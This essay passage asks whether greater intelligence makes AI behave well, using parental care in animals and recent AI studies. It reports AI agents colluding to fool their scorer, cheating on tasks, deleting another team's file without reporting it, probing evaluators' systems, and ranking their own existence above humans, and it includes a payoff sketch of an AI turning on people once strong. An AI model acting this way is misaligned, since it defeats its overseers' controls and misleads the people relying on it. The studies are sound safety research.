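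His account of evolution supports the same conclusion. He says natural selection promotes selfishness and, in social animals, a drive for dominance. A bat's echolocation picks out what is relevant to the bat, including the insects it is about to eat. He doesn't expect AI to want power, because engineers and users select it for being useful. That may be right, but it's a claim about how people make AI and doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

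Heylighen's argument is stronger for language models, since they learn what is relevant from human writing, much of which expresses moral views. But human writing also teaches a model how swindlers think, and a good swindler knows what matters to his victim. A model that can predict both kind and cruel behaviour has learned about human values, but it won't necessarily act on the kind ones. Heylighen says that models need guardrails, meaning extra training to refuse requests such as instructions for making a bomb. They would hardly need this training if absorbing human values were enough to make them behave well.

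An AI might also use what it has learned from people to think of a few promising plans, then choose the one that makes the most paperclips. Heylighen replies that forcing a model to pursue a single goal would make it less flexible and creative, and therefore less intelligent. If so, a single-minded AI would be at a disadvantage against more balanced ones, which would be somewhat reassuring. But such an AI could still exist, so the orthogonality thesis could still be true.

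### Cooperation that depends on strength

An AI without moral goals might still treat people well because it needs them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can cooperate out of self-interest. But each player in that game can punish the other equally, and an AI might become much stronger than the people it deals with.

Suppose cooperating with people is worth 1,000 units to an AI over the long run, measured by whatever it wants. An attempt to seize everything would gain it 10,000 units if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. While its chance of success is 1%, an attack is worth only 100 units on average, so it cooperates. Once the chance rises above 10%, an attack is worth more than cooperating, and at 50% it is worth 5,000 units. The AI's goals and its attitude to people are the same throughout. As it grows stronger, it may also gain less from cooperating, because it can do for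 itself what people used to do for it.

Bostrom warned that an AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi might promote human welfare for as long as this led to more digits, and turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them. While it is weak, an AI that only needs people may act the same way as one that cares about them, so its good behaviour then is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. Parental care doesn't depend on strength in this way. A mother elephant protects her newborn even though it can't reward or punish her.

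Other AIs of similar strength might keep a powerful AI in check, but they would protect people only if they cared about people or found them useful. Bostrom also mentions that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, because it may miss out on good deals if others don't trust it. It might let them inspect its workings to confirm the change. It would then keep its word even after it became strong enough to break it safely.

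In this case, purely instrumental reasoning would give an AI something like a moral goal. But people would have to make the bargain while the AI still needed them, and be able to check its goals reliably. They would also have to get the terms right, because an AI that cared only about keeping its promises would have no reason to give them anything they forgot to ask for.

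## How capability and conduct are related in today's AI systems

Step 5 of the argument from parental care is that what is true of animals is also true of AI. The biology of care gives little reason to believe this. Care evolved because it helped animals' offspring and other relatives survive and breed, and a language model has no offspring or relatives. Engineers can copy a model, but the copies don't need it to feed or defend them.

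Heylighen contrasts a thirsty animal, which will travel far to find water, with a river, which does nothing when it runs dry. The animal acts because natural selection has given it a drive to keep itself going, which the river lacks. He argues that language models lack this drive too, and that their goals come from the prompts people type. He finds this reassuring, since a system with no urge to survive or dominate has no motive to get rid of us. But it would also have no inborn urge to protect anyone.

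Abilities and conduct might be harder to separate in AI than in animals. Mice can switch between attacking pups and caring for them while their intelligence apparently stays the same, because care depends on its own brain circuit. A language model gets its abilities and its conduct from much the same training. Researchers can study how the two are related by experimenting on AI systems directly, rather than inferring it from mice.

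Some experiments on today's AI systems measure moral knowledge, which is the ability to tell what people consider right or wrong. Others measure stated values, which are what a system says it prefers when asked. Others measure conduct, which is what a system does when it has a task and some freedom in how to carry it out.

### How a language model picks up human values

A language model first learns to predict text. Suppose its training text includes thousands of stories in which someone finds a lost wallet and usually returns it or feels guilty about keeping it. To predict these stories well, the model has to learn that people expect a lost wallet to go back to its owner, just as it has to learn that wallets hold money. The model can learn what the writers thought without having evolved the social instincts they had.

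At this stage the model has moral knowledge but no settled conduct, because it can continue a thief's diary as readily as a saint's. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers and adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose a model would help with a fraud in 60% of cases before this training and in 2% afterwards. The training has mainly changed which of its abilities it usually uses. The model still knows how fraud works, and it may have learned nothing new about why fraud is wrong.

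Myers and Everett point out that such training produces behaviour people approve of, which isn't the same as concern for anyone's welfare. They cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety work. They say a capable model without that work doesn't show the same agreement.

Rewards can also teach a model to cheat, because training strengthens whatever raises its score. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents were meant to work separately, but they sent each other over 70,000 messages through an unauthorised bulletin board, trying to find ways to fool the program that scored them. Agents in the test also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for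 sharing AI models. This is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's view, because the agents went far beyond anything a user had asked for, even though they may have had no drive to survive.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

The closest thing to the mouse experiments is a study by Betley and colleagues (2025), *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to programming. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time after the fine-tuning and never before it.

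*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the user had a legitimate educational reason for wanting it.

The educational version is the most useful comparison for the argument about intelligence. Models trained on it learned to write the same flawed code as the other models, so the training should have had much the same effect on their abilities. The difference was in what the code implied about the assistant. Giving someone insecure code for a security class is helpful, while secretly giving it to someone who trusts you is a betrayal, and only the models trained to betray users in this way started behaving badly elsewhere.

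Fine-tuning did reduce ability somewhat. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that about a third of the Qwen model's answers were incoherent. They avoided this problem by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were then misaligned, but 99% were coherent, and the effect appeared even in very small models. The change in conduct therefore doesn't require a loss of ability or an especially capable model.

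Researchers disagree about what has changed inside the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the effect as erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which would mean the model was capable of the bad conduct all along. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found internal features that correspond to something like a bad character, and restored good conduct by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. In both accounts the model keeps its moral knowledge. Learning to cheat can have a similar effect. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

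These results support the gloomy reading of the animal evidence, since a capable model can lose its good conduct after a small amount of training. They also give the hopeful reading some support, because a small amount of training can restore that conduct. But the breadth of the effect should worry anyone who hopes to install a single caring rule without changing a model's other behavior, because training these models on code also led them to praise tyranny, which nobody had trained them to do.

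### Does reasoning make a model more selfish?

Fine-tuning changes a model's conduct directly. Researchers can also make a model reason more and see whether its conduct changes, as Li and Shirado (2025) did with economic games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*.

In the main game, each of four players decides whether to put its points into a common pot. The pot doubles, and the players share it equally. Suppose each starts with 100 points. If all four contribute, each ends with 200. If only three contribute, the pot grows from 300 to 600, so each contributor ends with 150 and the fourth player ends with 250. If nobody contributes, they all stay at 100. Each player does better by keeping its points, whatever the others do, but the group does best when everyone contributes.

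GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered straight away. When Li and Shirado made it work through 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in only 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also cut contributions by more than half. They then compared models from four developers with versions designed to reason before answering. The figures are the number of trials out of 100 in which the model cooperated:

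| Models | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, with reasoning | Common pot, without reasoning | Common pot, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI GPT-4o and o1** | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking** | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek V3 and R1** | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on** | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every row, but by very different amounts. Claude with thinking on still cooperated far more than DeepSeek V3 did without it. Each developer's training seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the model reasoned.

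The drop is also smaller when the task is to share. When given money to divide with another player, GPT-4o nearly always gave half. The reasoning model o1 gave 42% on average, but gave nothing in 16% of trials. Models may therefore be giving the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma, which is to defect, as if it were an exam question. In one trial, the last step GPT-4o listed for itself was to secure its own interest, which most people wouldn't call moral thinking.

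Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds, telling the models only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups made up entirely of o1 earned 740. Each member of the o1 groups would have earned more if they had all cooperated, so they did poorly even by a selfish standard. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by exploiting them, and GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on. Proto and colleagues found the opposite among students. Those who scored higher on an intelligence test learned to cooperate in a repeated game. But the students knew that another round was likely, and they played many games, so they could learn from experience that cooperating earned them more.

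Developers have greatly changed how they train models since these models were released, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The experiment still counts against the idea that more reasoning will by itself make an AI kinder. A model can use extra reasoning to work out what others need or how much it can keep for itself.

### Preferences that become more consistent

Capability might affect a model's values without improving them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the stated values of 23 language models using 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They also swapped the order, in case a model tended to pick whichever came first.

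The researchers checked whether each model's answers formed a consistent ranking. If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a book, it should prefer a parrot to a book. A model that preferred the book would have circular preferences, and one that answered at random would have them for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them for less than 1% of sets. Larger models were also less often indifferent between outcomes.

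To turn the choices into numbers, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for some wavering between answers. The chance that a model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)],

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the parrot has an average value of 1 and the book 0, and each σ² is 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should pick the parrot about 84% of the time. The better such numbers predict a model's choices, the more its preferences resemble a single scale of value. They predicted the choices of larger models better.

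In some cases the models placed their own existence above human well-being. Some of their preferences were hostile to particular individuals, and they also had political biases. The philosopher Steve Petersen hoped that seeking coherence would lead an AI towards ethics, but these models became more coherent without reliably becoming more ethical. One model's political bias did fall when the team trained it further to match the values of a citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to questions outside the training material.

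These are stated values, and it is hard to know how much they affect conduct. A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no option for "no view", and its choice has no consequences. Many people would also give odd answers to 500 such questions and still behave decently. The finding is still evidence against the view that language models only repeat scattered opinions from their training, since scattered opinions wouldn't fit on one scale so well.

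### Cheating by models of similar capability

Conduct is easier to judge when a model has a job to do. The security company Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks and checks whether they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

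OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. We can't conclude anything about intelligence from that gap alone, because the models may differ in capability.

Artificial Analysis' (2026) Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, allows a rough check. In November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 points, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57.

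Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, each of the two Claude models in 4.1%, and every Gemini 4 model in the test in at least 8.0%. If capability determined conduct, these models should cheat at about the same rate, with Sol perhaps cheating slightly more than the rest. The differences between Sol and the Claude models could be partly chance, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

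Grok 4.7 is a more extreme case, cheating in 50.9% of runs. Its predecessor, Grok 4.6, scored 61 on an earlier version of the index in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the same version and cheated in 14.1% of runs. Unless Grok became much less capable between versions, Grok 4.7 is about as capable as Claude Opus 5, yet it cheated more than three times as often.

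Across all 20 models, the more capable ones tend to cheat less. The seven with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also lead the index. The four open-weight models (those whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model) cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and open-weight models were well behind on the index in October. This resembles the evidence on human crime, in which intelligence and good conduct tend to go together. But the leading companies also spend heavily on training their models to behave well, and comparing finished models can't separate the effect of this training from that of capability.

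A low cheating rate also doesn't mean a model behaves well in other ways. Gray Swan tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and Google's newest models were among the best at resisting them.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by giving them hacking tasks in a simulated network, with rules about which systems they may attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked broke the rules at least sometimes, and that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks the details of training largely explain the differences between models. One test was impossible to solve because of a mistake, and a model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

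AISI then asked models about what they had done. They did not always admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. This could mean they lacked moral knowledge, since some may have honestly misunderstood the rules. But in some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then did it anyway. These runs are the closest current AI comes to the amoralist, who judges an act wrong and isn't moved by the judgement. They don't yet refute motivational internalism, because a model can state a rule without sincerely accepting it.

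Telling AI models the rules reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it, so ignorance of the rules doesn't seem to be the only cause. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs with an ordinary prompt, but in only 8.5% with a prompt that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The models' abilities hadn't changed, so a few sentences can greatly improve conduct. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four of the models cheated more when given anti-cheating instructions.

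The study also shows that cheating complicates comparisons of capability and conduct, because it can make a model look more capable than it is. Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Unless testers catch the cheating, test scores partly measure bad conduct.

### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Most people have never seen figures like these and have to judge an AI by how clever it appears. Myers and Everett ran nine experiments, with 3,895 people in total, to find out what people conclude from apparent intelligence. In several of them, participants read about a character, either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Experts had found the character very unintelligent, but a breakthrough (a pill, in Tom's case) then raised its intelligence to a superhuman level. Participants rated the character before and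 after the breakthrough.

People might take "intelligent" to mean wise or thoughtful, so in the later experiments Myers and Everett told them to think only of the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were. They also asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid hurting them. People could reasonably expect a more intelligent AI to have more moral competence, but they had no similar reason to expect more moral motivation, because the story didn't mention any change in OmegaAI's goals.

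In one experiment with 362 participants, people expected the breakthrough to increase both moral competence and moral motivation. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for both Tom and OmegaAI, while ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.75 for OmegaAI. Trust in OmegaAI rose by around two points, but trust in Tom hardly changed. Perhaps people find a brilliant but cruel man easier to imagine than a cruel machine.

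These ratings might reflect a vague impression that clever things are good, so in the last experiment Myers and Everett asked people directly how much the gain in intelligence would change each quality. People still said it would increase moral motivation, by about as much for the AI as for the man. But they also expected both to become more dangerous. People who expected a larger rise in moral motivation tended to expect more trustworthiness and less danger.

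Some of the effect may come from the wording. One question about motivation was about how fair the character was, and its wording included being unbiased and impartial, which many people would consider a skill. An AI of "very low" intelligence may also sound too primitive to be concerned about anything, so any increase in intelligence would seem to add some concern.

A better defence of the participants is that more capable models often do behave better at present, so someone who trusts the cleverest AI may not be badly mistaken. Myers and Everett reply that such a person would be right for the wrong reason. If safety training produces the good conduct, the rule of thumb will fail when a company cuts that training to keep up with its competitors, or when someone fine-tunes an open model to remove its effects. The rule can already mislead a buyer, who would choose Gemini 4 Carbon over GPT-6.2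 Sol because it scores three points higher.

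## Whether AI should be built to care as a parent does

If capability doesn't reliably make an AI behave well, developers who want it to treat people well have to give it a motive to do so. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks developers should copy a mother's concern for her baby.

### Hinton's proposal

Hinton made the proposal in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He said that technology companies were trying to keep AI submissive, and that this would fail because AI would become much smarter than people and get around their controls. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reports that Hinton compared such an AI to an adult who bribes a three-year-old with candy. Hinton also expects any smart AI agent to adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting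 more control.

The only case Hinton could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, who can't bear to hear it cry. He told Zhao (2025), a journalist, that evolution had done a great deal to shape this response. An AI with a similar concern for people would use its greater intelligence on their behalf. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said at Ai4. He told Zhao that he had held this view for only a few months.

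Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build such an AI. When someone in Toronto asked him in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered, "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes this answer and his view that we have to make AI "care about us more than it cares about itself".

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an example Hinton gave in September 2026. Suppose someone tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton accepts that intelligence helps an AI understand what people mean. But he thinks the main concern of today's systems is to achieve whatever goal they are given, and that more intelligence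 might make us safer only if their main concern were our well-being. This is close to Darwin's view that conscience needs both intellect and social instincts.

Hinton supports other measures besides maternal AI. He joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). In November 2026, he told Kennedy that people were putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026).

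### How well the analogy fits

A baby controls its mother only in a limited sense. Its needs largely determine what she tries to do, but she decides how to do it, and she overrules the baby whenever she thinks its wishes are bad for it. For example, she won't let a toddler have a knife he reaches for. If AI treated people this way, people might be safe and well fed but have little say in how they lived.

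Pets are arguably another example of a less intelligent being influencing a more intelligent one, as when a dog gets a walk by whining at the door. Most owners are fond of their dogs, but they also neuter them, choose which ones may breed, and sometimes give them away when they move. So even real affection from a more powerful being doesn't guarantee treatment we would accept for ourselves.

#### People are not an AI's offspring

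An AI might be able to care about people even though we aren't descended from it. The brain mechanisms of care don't require shared genes, since mouse fathers groom unrelated pups and people love their adopted children.

Kinship matters more for maintaining care. A mother who neglects her young leaves fewer descendants, so natural selection works against neglect in every generation. Nothing would do this automatically for AI. Developers would have to find and correct uncaring systems themselves, while the market might favour other traits. A chatbot succeeds commercially when people keep coming back to it, which might produce a system that is good at getting attention, like a begging chick, rather than at providing care.

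#### Divided and misplaced care

Even a devoted mother's interests partly conflict with her infant's, mainly because she may have other young. An AI would have other users, and perhaps goals of its own. If one system looked after eight billion people, it would have to weigh some people's needs against others'. If each AI were devoted to a single owner, it might endanger everyone else, as a bear does when defending her cubs. Hinton's proposal needs an AI that cares about people in general, and natural selection doesn't usually produce that kind of care in mothers.

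Care can also attach to the wrong object, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick. An AI would learn about people's needs from evidence such as words, faces and sensor readings. If its training rewarded it whenever people looked happy, it might come to care about smiles and find that drugs produce more of them than friendship does. Greater intelligence would help it tell a contented person from a drugged one, but it would act on the difference only if it had learned to care about people rather than their smiles.

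#### Children grow up

Most parental care is temporary. Burying beetle larvae leave the carcass where their parents feed them within about a week, and human parents spend years preparing their children to manage without them. People would never catch up with a superintelligence, so they would stay dependent on it. Care that faded over time, as a parent's usually does, would not be enough for them.

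The closest human case may be parents who look after a severely disabled son or daughter for life. Many do so devotedly, which suggests that care doesn't have to end when a child reaches adulthood. But doctors, relatives and courts can step in if the parents become cruel or exhausted. Hinton said at Ai4 that mothers have social pressure as well as instinct to care for their babies. An AI more powerful than everyone around it would face no such pressure, so its motives would have to be more dependable than a human mother's.

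### Would a caring AI keep its care?

Hinton said at Ai4 that most superintelligent AI mothers wouldn't want to lose their maternal instinct "because they don't want us to die". A mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her baby for the same reason that an AI with the goal of making paperclips would protect that goal.

This is a good argument, but it applies only to changes the AI foresees and can prevent. A system that rewrites part of its own code to become faster might accidentally damage its concern for people. By October 2026 Hinton himself was questioning whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last in a system able to modify its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which cites the news agency EFE.

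Small risks add up if an AI rewrites itself often. Suppose each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of leaving the AI's care for people intact, independently of the others. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that it still cares is about 37%. Raising the chance per rewrite to 99.99% raises this to about 90%. An AI that cared about people would have a reason to check its rewrites, and it might become very good at this. But it would need to check them well from the start, because once it stopped caring, it would have no reason to restore that care.

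In experiments, fine-tuning models on the narrow task of writing insecure code changed how they treated people in general, which makes such accidents easier to imagine. Hinton's word "most" is also worrying, because if a few powerful systems stopped caring about people, people would depend on the rest to protect them.

### Objections to using a mother as the model

#### Machines lack the biology of care

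The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that machines lack, according to TechCentral.ie. The same article argues that a machine can at best simulate caring, which doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave when its incentives change.

The research on mice supports Thagard's claim about biology, because hormones such as prolactin do a lot to prepare a mother for her pups. But it doesn't follow that only hormones could do this. In mice, they work partly by making some brain cells respond more strongly to pups, and training can also change how strongly parts of an artificial network respond to something. Whether such a network would feel anything matters greatly for ethics, but people's safety depends on what the system does.

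The worry about incentives is more serious, though it isn't really about biology. A nephew who looks after his rich aunt for the inheritance has a normal human brain, but he may stop visiting if she changes her will. An AI that looked after people only to get something else could be unreliable for the same reason. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* summarises a response from researchers who agree with Thagard but think there is more to the problem than biochemistry. One of their reasons is that simulated emotion is "strategic". If they are right, developers need more than a system's kind words to tell whether it wants people to do well for their own sake.

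#### People are not babies

Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and longtime friend of Hinton's, told CNN at the same conference that he had framed the problem wrongly. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should choose to give up their dignity or be asked to.

Suppose a 60-year-old woman wants to climb a mountain and has a one in a hundred chance of dying on it. A friend might try to talk her out of it and then help her pack. Someone looking after a two-year-old would keep the child off the mountain. An AI that treated adults as a mother treats an infant would also stop the woman from climbing, and it could be very effective at doing so.

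This seems to me a good reason not to copy a mother's care for an infant too closely, but it isn't a reason to build AI that doesn't care about us. Friends and good nurses care about people without taking decisions away from them, and developers could aim for this kind of care. Hinton could reply that we may not get to choose, because a superintelligence will do what it likes and we will be lucky if it likes us. Li described AI as a powerful tool, and tools don't have attitudes to their users. Their disagreement is mostly about whether AI will remain a tool.

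Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive of OpenAI, proposed at the conference that people build collaborative relationships with AI instead of trying to instil human values in it. Collaboration would respect human agency better than having AI mother us. But an AI that works with us only because it benefits may stop once it is strong enough to do without us.

#### The gender model

Other critics object to the idea of a maternal instinct. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* points out that many women don't bond with their babies immediately and that research often finds the bond is learned over time. Critics also argue that the belief in an automatic maternal instinct was popularised largely by men and is rooted in religious stereotypes, eugenics and gender bias. TechCentral.ie argues that having equal numbers of men and women in AI companies would not change whose interests the systems serve,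 because developers answer to the people who can afford to build those systems.

Hinton can accept most of this and drop the word "maternal". Fathers do most of the caring in many fish species, male mice have the brain circuits for parental care, and human fathers and adoptive parents look after babies well. His argument requires only a carer who is cleverer than the one it cares for. The criticism does make building such an AI look harder, because if human parents partly learn to care through months of feeding and comforting a child, there may be no single instinct to copy.

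TechCentral.ie's point about power would still hold even if engineers solved that problem, because a company could build a system that cares deeply about its customers and very little about anyone else.

### Other ways to build in concern for others

Before Hinton's proposal, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested looking to mammals in general for AI's values. Their 2017 paper *Mammalian Value Systems* divides human values into three parts: values we share with other mammals, human thinking, and the results of social and cultural history. They drew on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who argued that all mammals share basic emotional systems, including those for care, play, fear, rage and distress at separation.

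Modeling AI on mammalian emotions has the advantage that scientists can study those emotions in the brain without first settling what human morality requires. Care would also be one motive among several, which is more realistic than an AI with only a maternal instinct. But mammalian motives lead some male mice to kill pups, and few people would want an AI capable of rage. Engineers would have to choose which motives to copy, and they can't learn which ones are good by studying mammals.

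Yann LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which fixed guardrails limit what a system may do to reach its goals. LeCun also suggested that the drive to care for one's young may, as a side effect, lead people to protect small, helpless animals of other species. If so, a parental drive could usefully extend beyond its original object.

LeCun and Hinton both want to build in empathy, but LeCun also wants to build in submission, which Hinton expects a superintelligence to escape. A guardrail such as "don't run people over" is fairly easy to turn into a test that a computer can apply, because a car can detect a person in its path. Such a test is much harder to write for empathy, so developers would probably have to train the system to recognise empathy from examples, and it could learn the wrong lesson from them.

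Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that care might emerge in an AI without anyone specifying it. He thinks people feel some empathy for animals because we model others with the same circuits we use to model ourselves, which is the most efficient way to do it. In his view, a sentient AI might do the same, so it could be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans.

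Sutskever's mechanism is somewhat plausible, since many animals become distressed when others around them are. But torturers can predict someone's pain without wanting it to stop, so the mechanism might give an AI an understanding of others' pain without a motive to relieve it.

Patel raised a different problem, that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs. If ten billion people and a trillion sentient AIs all counted equally, people would have about 1% of the total moral weight. An AI could then care sincerely about sentient life and still sacrifice human interests whenever they conflicted with those of other AIs.

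### An artificial child that learns to care

Csaba Balogh, a researcher at Semmelweis University in Hungary, took up Hinton's proposal in November 2026 but reversed the roles. Balogh argues that a machine must start as a child and learn to care before it can be a mother. In Balogh's small simulations, a "mother" network teaches a "child" network to consider other people's needs and is then removed. Balogh then checks whether the child network still considers those needs in new situations, when its own task is rewarded more, and as it continues to learn.

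#### A learner that ignores the people it affects

Balogh starts with a theorem about a learner that takes no account of the people it affects. Suppose its only aim is to maximise

J = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where each *r* is the reward it receives for itself at one step, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E means the average over everything that might happen. Suppose also that its learning depends only on J and its starting state. Then it will learn exactly the same behaviour whatever counts as harm to anyone else.

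For example, suppose a robot earns points for stacking boxes and can also hand out water, which cures people in one world and kills them in another. Everything else is the same in both worlds, including what the robot sees, what it earns, and what happens next in the simulation. Since J doesn't include people's health, J is the same too, so learning changes the robot in the same way at the first step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. Balogh checked this by swapping all the labels for harm in a simulation, and the learner developed identically.

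The robot isn't hostile to people, but more training or a better memory would only make it stack more boxes. In Balogh's main simulation, a child with no measure of harm almost never poisoned anyone because it almost never gave anyone water, and it let requests for water lapse at a rate of 0.354 per step.

The theorem is close to being true by definition, and Balogh notes that the proof takes one line. It still makes clear that care needs at least one source of information that depends on what happens to other people. A language model's training has such sources, since people write about what hurts them and the raters who compare the model's answers may prefer kind ones. Balogh says the theorem doesn't rule out care arising from richer training and doesn't show that a language model's knowledge about care has no effect.

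#### The water world

In the main simulation, a few people sometimes get thirsty. At each step there is a 50% chance of a new request for water, and the child has two steps to meet it. The child can give someone water, work on its own task for a reward, do a faster version of the task that earns one point more but uses up all the remaining time, or replace the water, which is sometimes poisoned. Giving clean water to the person who asked earns 3 points as thanks. Balogh compares the child to one who wants to keep playing a video game when someone asks for a glass of water.

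People supply the definition of harm in advance. An action scores 1 if it does no harm, 0.2 if it lets a request lapse, and 0 if it poisons someone. But a harmless action can make later harm unavoidable, so the child learns a second score that looks ahead to the best outcome it can still guarantee. These are the scores when the water is poisoned and two steps remain:

| Action | Immediate score | Score when looking ahead |
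|---|---|---|
| **Replace the water** | 1 | 1 |
| **Do its own task** | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Do the faster task** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Give the water** | 0 | 0 |

If the child does its own task first, only one step remains and the water is still poisoned, so it must either poison the person or let them go thirsty. Replacing the water first lets the child serve clean water at the next step. No one showed the child that it should replace the water, but it discovered this in every run.

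#### A veto instead of a penalty

Balogh uses these scores as a veto. The child may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, among those with the highest score. It then takes whichever permitted action brings it the most reward.

The alternative of subtracting points for causing harm fails when a reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. In a choice between helping for 3 points and neglecting someone for a reward *r* minus a penalty *c*, neglect scores higher when *r* is above 3 + *c*. With a penalty of 10, this happens when the reward is above 13, and with a penalty of 1,000, when it is above 1,003. Reducing the value of a harmful action by half, or even by 99%, fails similarly if a single reward is large enough.

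The veto is a more precise version of Hinton's demand that AI should care about us more than about itself. It puts other people's needs ahead of the child's reward, so no increase in the reward can outweigh them. It also resembles LeCun's guardrails, except that the child learns the scores used to rule out actions.

#### How the mother teaches

The mother has to do more than correct the child's mistakes. If she meets the person's request herself and the child still keeps both its task reward and the thanks, the child always gets more reward by neglecting the request. In Balogh's simulations, when the mother only corrected the child, it didn't learn to help, because she did the work. The method that succeeds is for her to protect the person and also end the child's turn with no reward.

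The child must also judge harm by what happens to people, not by what someone reports. Balogh gave some children a new action, hiding, which earned as much reward as the fast task and falsified the evidence of harm. A child that had learned from reports hid at nearly every step and caused harm at a rate of 0.264 per step, about 22 times the unavoidable level, while the reported rate was zero. A child whose scores depended on the actual state of the person treated hiding as neglect from the first time it saw someone go without water.

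#### The 270 and 486 episodes

Further learning could damage the child's judgement, as fine-tuning can damage a language model's behaviour. Balogh studied this by adding a second small world in which the child has to answer someone within two steps. The child can draft an answer privately, then say it or replace it. One word is harmful if spoken.

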